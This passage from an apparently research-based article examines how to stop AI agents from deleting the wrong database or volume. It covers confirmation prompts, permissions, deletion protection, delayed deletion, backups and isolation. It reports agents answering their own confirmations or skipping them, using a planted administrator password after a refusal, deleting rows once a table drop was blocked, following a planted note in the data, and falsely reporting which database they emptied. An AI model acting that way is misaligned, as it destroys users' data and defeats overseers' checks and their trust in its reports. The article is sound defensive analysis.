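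Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, but the earlier one presented them as a log, while the final one connected them in a sentence explaining that the attachment came from the raw invoice data. The sentence seemed to help. Bad approvals fell by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, although the difference could be chance, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People also took about five seconds less than with the log.

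The volunteers caught far more violations than Anthropic's testers did, even with the shortest prompt. This is unsurprising, since reviewing requests was their only task and half the requests were bad. Their results are more useful for comparing prompts than for predicting how many errors a busy developer would miss. Most of the violations involved something other than a wrong target, but in both cases the command doesn't contain the evidence that reveals the problem.

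### Fewer prompts and better prompts

A simple calculation shows how these factors combine:

missed errors = prompts × share with a wrong target × chance that the reviewer misses it

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and five have the wrong target. The harness could ask a person to confirm all 1,000, or only the 50 that would be hardest to undo. If those 50 include four of the five errors, the fifth goes ahead without a prompt and has to be added to the total number of wrong-target actions carried out.

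| Design | Prompts | Wrong-target share | Miss rate | Approved errors | Errors without a prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything, showing the command | 1,000 | 0.5% | 86.4% | 4.3 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Ask about the riskiest, showing the command | 50 | 8% | 83% | 3.3 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Ask about the riskiest, showing the consequence | 50 | 8% | 24.2% | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 |

The first miss rate is the overall rate for Anthropic's testers, and the second is their rate early in a session. The third comes from the best prompt in the test by Hossain and colleagues. These experiments were very different, so the totals illustrate the arithmetic and don't predict what would happen in practice.

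In this example, asking less often doesn't help on its own. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even when they were fresh, and the small gain in attention from fewer prompts only makes up for the error that no longer triggers one. The improvement comes from giving the reviewer better evidence. Fewer prompts leave time to examine it, since 50 prompts at 33 seconds each take about 28 minutes, while 1,000 at 16 seconds each take about four and a half hours.

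*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a stronger argument for asking less often. Every routine prompt uses some of the attention that a person will need for a dangerous one, so a harness that asks about more actions can be less safe than one that asks about fewer. Whether this happens depends on how quickly attention declines. If it declined more steeply than in the table, the design that asks about fewer actions would be safer.

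The harness should choose which 50 actions to ask about based on what the target is and whether the team can undo the change. To do this, it must query the target's identity before prompting the person. The wording of a command is a poor guide, as it was for text-based filters.

### When the agent can answer the prompt

Software designers added typed confirmations to make people pause. An agent can answer one in the terminal by typing the target's name, such as "orders", which takes one more step and lets the deletion go ahead without alerting anyone else. Many commands also have an option that skips the prompt, which the agent can add itself.

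*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that they often confirmed an action even though they recognised the harm when questioned. In one experiment, the researchers stopped runs one click before confirming a booking and made two copies of each. They let the agent carry on in one copy and, in the other, first asked it whether the action should go ahead as it stood.

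When agents were asked to reconsider and the relevant fact was in the record on the screen, they answered "stop" in 29 to 45% of harmful tasks, and harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 percentage points. They answered "stop" in only 2 to 14% of harmful tasks when the fact was in an email they had read several screens earlier. Asking the agent to reconsider therefore gives some protection, but it can't replace asking a person. Because it works better when the evidence is visible, the harness should show the target's identity again when the agent has to decide.

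A confirmation is only sure to come from a person if it uses a channel that the agent can't write to, such as a dialog that belongs to the harness or a message to the person's phone. The service that carries out the deletion should require proof of that approval. Otherwise, the agent could skip the confirmation by sending the request directly to the service.

A summary written by the agent can mislead the user. An agent misled by `staging.env` would ask, "May I delete the staging database `orders`?" The user did want that database deleted, so they would naturally say yes. The only person who could have corrected the agent's false belief now shares it. The harness should build the summary from the server's responses and label any explanation from the agent as the agent's.

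Hossain and colleagues designed a separate monitor that records the agent's actions and works out their consequences without using the agent's account of them. In a test of the monitor, it detected only 89.2% of 120 violations. In the remaining cases, a reviewer would have received a prompt without a warning about the violation, and might have trusted it more because it looked thorough.

Agents also need a good way to ask when they are unsure. In tests by Ji and colleagues, one model asked more often in a harness with an explicit tool for asking questions, though the tool may not have been the reason. An agent that finds three old branches can use such a tool to ask which one the person meant and wait for the answer. Without it, the agent may leave the task unfinished or pick the most likely branch.

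The question should help the user tell the candidates apart. A yes to "Should I delete the old branch?" doesn't establish which branch the user means. It is better to list all three branches with their authors and the dates of their last changes, and to include "none of these" as an option. Similar names need extra care, as the newborn study suggests. A user could easily confuse db1 with db2, but would be less likely to confuse "live customer database" with "standby copy".

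An agent connected to the wrong server has no reason to ask a person to confirm the target, so in the `staging.env` case the harness has to ask when the server's response doesn't match the authorised target.

### What a useful prompt contains

A prompt for the `staging.env` case needs five pieces of information, and the agent shouldn't be the source of any of them:

| Item | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
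| Intended target | `orders` in staging, at 10.0.4.12 | The user's own words and the company's list |
| Target that answered | `orders` at 10.0.8.20, marked "production" | An identity query on the same connection |
| Difference | **Wrong server and wrong environment** | The harness's comparison |
| Effect | Deletes 3 million rows, last read today | A query to the database |
| What can be undone | Backup from 02:00; later changes would be lost | The backup system |

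The confirmation request should first state how the targets differ, because a person who sees two long addresses may not compare them. It should also quote the user's original request, so the user doesn't have to rely on memory or on the agent's interpretation. Hossain and colleagues also recommend linking each statement to the record that supports it, so a reviewer can check a surprising claim without reading the whole log.

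The confirmation prompt should note missing information on its own line. If the server returned no environment marker, the prompt should show "environment unknown", because without that line it would look like a prompt for a server that had passed every check. The prompt should also show whether anyone has successfully restored the backup, since knowing only that a backup exists is a weaker assurance.

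When the harness finds a definite mismatch, the prompt shouldn't offer an "approve" button. The user can cancel, have the agent reconnect to the intended server, or deliberately change the authorised target and start the checks again. Similarly, the Bronx hospital's system gave a clinician who typed the wrong details one chance to correct them, and blocked the order after a second wrong entry.

A refusal like this also needs to be reversible. While testing the system, the hospital found that a clinician who misidentified a patient could not place any more orders for that patient until the visit ended. The hospital had to fix this fault before launch.

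## Limiting and undoing the damage when the check fails

Suppose the company's list of environments still labels 10.0.4.12 as staging, but that server went live last week and nobody changed its marker. The harness compares the server's responses with the list and finds a match, so the agent tries to delete a live table. The loss then depends on whether the agent's credentials allow the deletion and whether anyone can restore the data.

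Kaya and colleagues tested both permissions and recovery in their November 2026 database study. They preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and decision rules before the main runs.

### A staging clean-up run against production

In the first part of the study, which used no AI, the researchers scripted 22 typical mistakes and ran them on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Each database system held the data of an invented shop, with separate production and staging areas. Every fiftieth production record was marked as protected. If the researchers tried the system's own undo and protected records were still missing or altered, they counted the loss as permanent.

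One script ran a staging clean-up on production, a pure wrong-target error. With default settings, it caused permanent loss on all four systems. The researchers then tried two safeguards on the three systems that have user accounts. The first was a least-privilege account, set up as each vendor advises, which could read and change data but not drop tables or alter their structure. The second was a *denylist*, a filter that blocks commands matching dangerous patterns, such as an update with no condition. The clean-up got past each safeguard on its own and both combined.

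| Scripted mistake | Cases | Least privilege prevented | Denylist prevented | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging clean-up run on production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropping tables or databases | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Mass deletion of rows | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Mass update of rows | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Change of structure | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Command disguised to evade the filter | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

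The clean-up used ordinary deletions, which the account could make in either environment. The denylist failed for the same reason as other filters that read only the command. The denylist's success with mass updates isn't strong evidence that it works, because the researchers wrote the filter and the mistakes in the same week.

In the second part, six small open-weight models worked as agents on nine systems in 9,468 trials. The main comparison used four of the models and 12 kinds of task, with 432 trials per system under each permission setting. In two of the tasks, the agent had to clean up or reset staging, with prompts such as "Staging looks corrupted. Reset it completely."

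With default permissions, agents doing these two tasks permanently destroyed protected production data on only one system, Valkey, where it happened in 42 of 72 trials. Every Valkey connection starts in database 0, which held production, so an agent had to switch to database 1 before emptying staging. The agents' instructions included this layout.

Valkey had 57 trials with permanent loss in all. In 38 of them, the agent was working on a staging task and ran a flush, a command that empties databases, without first selecting staging. These 38 trials contain two different errors:

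- In 23 trials, the agent used `FLUSHDB`, which empties the current database. This was a wrong-target error caused by the default. If staging had been database 0, the same command would have emptied staging.
- In 15 trials, the agent used `FLUSHALL`, which empties every database on the server. This was an over-scope error, and no choice of default would have prevented it.

On the SQL systems, a session did not start inside the production data, so an agent that forgot to select staging would have received an error. The layout can also increase the risk. On Redis, a close relative of Valkey, both environments shared one database, and only a prefix on each key distinguished them. In the two staging tasks, agents destroyed production data in 46 of 72 trials.

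The agents often didn't notice their mistake. In nine of the Valkey trials, the agent stated in its final report that it had flushed database 1, when it had actually emptied production. A team that relied on these reports would have looked for damage in the wrong place.

Least privilege cut the Valkey losses in the staging tasks from 42 to zero, because the restricted account could not use either flush command. This protected production only by removing the commands from staging as well. Least privilege made no difference to the scripted clean-up, which used operations the account could still perform.

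Neither part of the study tested separate credentials for staging and production. The least-privilege account covered both.

### Lost backups and lost originals

Across the nine systems, 392 of the 3,887 default-permission trials in the main comparison ended in permanent loss. In 215 of those, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, and the original survived. Of these, 154 came from a task that listed the tables in use and told the agent to remove anything else. The list didn't include the backup, so the agent was following its instructions. In the other 61, the agent was trying to free disk space.

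Losing a backup is serious because it leaves the team exposed to the next mistake, but the shop still has its records. Losing a backup and losing the records themselves also lead to different conclusions about least privilege.

| System | Any protected rows, default → least privilege | Original rows, default → least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 13.2% → 0.2% | 11.1% → 0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% → 0% | 3.2% → 0% |
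| MongoDB | 6.9% → 0.2% | 1.2% → 0.2% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% → 5.1% | 4.9% → 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% → 6.9% | 7.2% → 6.7% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% → 3.7% | 3.2% → 3.0% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% → 3.7% | 3.9% → 3.5% |
| Cassandra | 0% → 0.2% | 0% → 0.2% |

SQLite has no user accounts, so the researchers could test it only with default permissions. On PostgreSQL, least privilege appears to cut losses by more than half, but it mainly stopped agents from dropping the backup. Agents lost just as many original rows, mostly through ordinary deletions that the account allowed. Many of those deletions came from a planted note in the data with instructions to delete cancelled orders, which is a different problem from choosing the wrong target.

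Agents also found other ways to delete data. In the disk-space task, after PostgreSQL refused to empty or drop a table, the agent deleted rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials. On MySQL this happened in 8 of 36 trials.

Kaya and colleagues attach several caveats to these results. They separated the original rows and broke down the Valkey flushes only after seeing the first results. Their trials aren't independent, since each system had only 12 kinds of task and repeated runs usually ended the same way. With so few separate tasks, no single system's improvement in original-row loss passes their strictest statistical test. The models were also small, and on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey they completed only 8 to 26% of ordinary tasks with default permissions. The researchers tested no leading models or commercial agents, and no human validated the automatic scoring. They also disclose that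 they make a database tool.

### What the recovery tests found

Without backups, 68 of the 80 scripted mistakes caused permanent loss on the four relational systems. When the researchers set up the minimum backup that each vendor documents beforehand, they recovered all the protected rows every time, including after the clean-up meant for staging that ran on production. Waiting 10 minutes before the restore made no difference.

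This shows that the documented instructions work, but the test was easier than a real recovery. The researchers made each backup just after loading the data, with no legitimate changes between the backup and the mistake. In a live shop, restoring an earlier copy could remove orders that customers had placed since the backup. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restore, so a team would have to check the accounts separately.

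The live agents worked without prepared backups, so only each system's default protection could help. Cassandra automatically saves a snapshot before emptying or dropping a table. With default permissions, agents destroyed protected rows in 62 of 432 Cassandra trials, and the snapshots undid every loss. The snapshots don't cover changes to individual rows, and the one permanent loss on Cassandra came from an update under least privilege.

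ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default. Restoring dropped tables reduced its losses from 68 trials to 17, but ClickHouse has no equivalent for deleted rows or emptied tables. The researchers added the recovery tests for Cassandra and ClickHouse after seeing the first results. They replayed each mistake and ran the restore only seconds later, but someone who noticed a dropped ClickHouse table after ten minutes would be too late to restore it under the default setting.

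The results for MySQL may be too pessimistic. MySQL keeps a log of changes by default, which can help to rebuild lost data, but the researchers loaded the data with the log off and cleared the log before each trial.

### Separate credentials for each environment

Suppose staging and production have different passwords, and the agent has only the staging one. If `PGHOST` contains the production address, `dropdb orders` still goes to production, but the server rejects the login, so the agent gets an error instead of silently dropping the production database.

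This protection depends on where the agent gets its password. In the `staging.env` example, it works if somebody pasted only the production address into the file. If they pasted a full connection string, the file also contains the production password and the login succeeds. The harness should therefore supply the credential, and production credentials shouldn't be in any file the agent can read.

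The PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file, and the agents in the database study sometimes used an administrator password that the researchers had planted. Under least privilege, the password appeared in the agent's input in 106 trials of the main set. The agent used it in 24 of them, and in 23 of those 24 the system had already refused one of its commands. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that no agent, however capable, can misuse a credential that nobody issued.

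Few organisations manage permissions this tightly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's permissions to its current task rather than granting a permanent set. Some services already support part of this. According to Abdelwahab, when an agent connects through Railway's own tool server, the user chooses which projects it can reach, and the agent receives short-lived tokens that aren't stored on disk.

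### Deletion protection

*Deletion protection* is a setting that makes a service reject requests to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off. If a team turns it on in production and leaves it off in staging, a delete command that works in staging will fail in production, even if the agent has mistaken production for staging.

Grafana Labs' *Deletion protection in Grafana Cloud* describes a safeguard against deletion that users can turn on or off in the web interface, through the API or in Terraform code. An agent with the same access could turn it off, so an administrator should not give the agent permission to change the setting.

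Deletion protection usually covers a resource as a whole but not its contents. It could stop an agent from deleting a database server, but not from logging in and deleting every row. It would have suited the DataTalks.Club case, where Terraform deleted the server itself. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* lists it among the measures Grigorev added the next day.

### Delayed deletion

With *delayed deletion*, the service accepts the command but keeps the data for a fixed period. An agent can still delete the wrong target, but someone can reverse the deletion during that period.

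Railway had a recovery period for deleted volumes before the PocketOS incident, but only for people who used its dashboard. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, antjanlaban (2026) described a deletion through the API. A database service would not start because two volumes were attached at the same path. On 13 April, the customer deleted one of them through the API and chose the volume with the production data. A staff member replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to the dashboard. Nobody in the thread mentioned Railway's disaster backups.

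The PocketOS deletion came 11 days later. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that the API now also keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. Railway began to delay deleting the volume's backups too. Abdelwahab explains in a post that the server calculates a deletion time and schedules the job for then. Until that time, the volume is frozen and workspace administrators can restore it through an emailed link, according to a Railway reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. Sending the link to people is sensible as long as the agent can't read their email.

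A frozen volume can't serve customers, so a mistaken deletion still causes an outage. The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake within 48 hours, and it doesn't cover tables or rows deleted inside a database that stays online.

Delayed deletion can confuse whoever ran the command. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, Railway told the user meirelon that a volume had been deleted, but it still appeared in the list. meirelon assumed that the deletion had failed and tried four more ways to remove the volume, including attaching it to new services and deleting those. An agent could easily do the same and damage something else. meirelon suggested that the message instead say that the volume is queued for deletion and kept for 48 hours. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, another customer couldn't redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted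 towards the storage limit.

### Backups that the agent cannot reach

A backup is much less useful if the command that destroys the data can also destroy the backup. At DataTalks.Club, the automated snapshots disappeared with the database because the deletion request allowed them to be deleted too, according to Gruntwork. In the database study, the backup was an ordinary table beside the original, and the agent's account could drop it.

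Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Of the backup methods it describes, only an exported copy stored elsewhere survives the deletion of the volume or project. The agent's credentials shouldn't give access to that copy. Some services can also block the deletion of a backup until a set date, as Google Cloud's *About backups* describes.

Restoring a backup loses any work done since the backup was made. A daily copy can be almost 24 hours old. *Point-in-time recovery* combines a full copy with a log of later changes, so a team can return to the moment just before a mistake. Railway's version creates a new database and leaves the original unchanged. This is safer than restoring over the existing data, which is itself destructive and can also hit the wrong target.

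Railway's guide recommends practising a restore and recording how long it took and how old the copy was. With such a drill, GitLab would have discovered that its daily backups didn't exist.

Some researchers have the agent undo its own actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes one such system, STRATUS, which saves the state before each group of changes and restores it if measured severity has increased. If that measure covers only the system the agent meant to change, it could miss damage elsewhere. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined, and that undoing effects outside the agent's own records was even rarer.

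### Which measures prevent the error

| Measure | Effect on a wrong-target deletion | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | Prevents it if the target is in another environment | Similar objects in the same environment |
| Least privilege or a denylist | Prevents it only if the operation is blocked | Any operation the task needs |
| Deletion protection | Prevents it while the setting is on | Rows and tables inside the resource |
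| Delayed deletion | Makes it recoverable for a limited time | The outage, and errors noticed too late |
| Snapshots and backups | Make it recoverable | Changes since the last copy, and the outage |

No backup can recall an email sent to the wrong customers, so for actions like this the team has to rely on prevention.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that requires approval for actions that are hard to undo, using 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could trace the action responsible. The rule required approval for the harmful action in all 29, while a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing did so in 18 of them. The stricter rule added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The harmful actions resulted from attacks, so the results don't show how often the rule would catch an agent's own mistake about the target.

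### Does isolation make target checks unnecessary?

If an agent can't reach production, it can't delete anything there by mistake. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, which discusses the DataTalks.Club incident, argues that an agent working in development should have no path to production, because a capable agent can often find a way around a blocked command. On this view, a team should spend its effort on separate accounts and networks instead of identity queries.

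Isolation is right for work that belongs entirely in a test environment. It would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and it doesn't depend on the agent checking anything. The main drawback is cost. Rootly accepts that separate cloud accounts may be excessive for a one-person project, and Grigorev settled for separate Terraform projects, deletion protection and independent backups.

But some tasks have to be done in production, such as restarting a crashed live service, removing an old app from customers' sites or rebuilding a standby server. At GitLab and Atlassian, the intended target and the wrong one were both in production, so separating production from staging would not have helped. The Railway customer's two volumes were even attached to the same service. OpenAI's agent had permission to delete three virtual machines and deleted three others instead.

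A team could extend isolation to individual objects. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes permissions that specify the exact object of an action as well as the tool. In the Railway case, a credential that could delete only one of the two volumes would have protected the other. But somebody would first have had to identify the volume that contained the production data, and a mistake would have produced a credential for the wrong volume.
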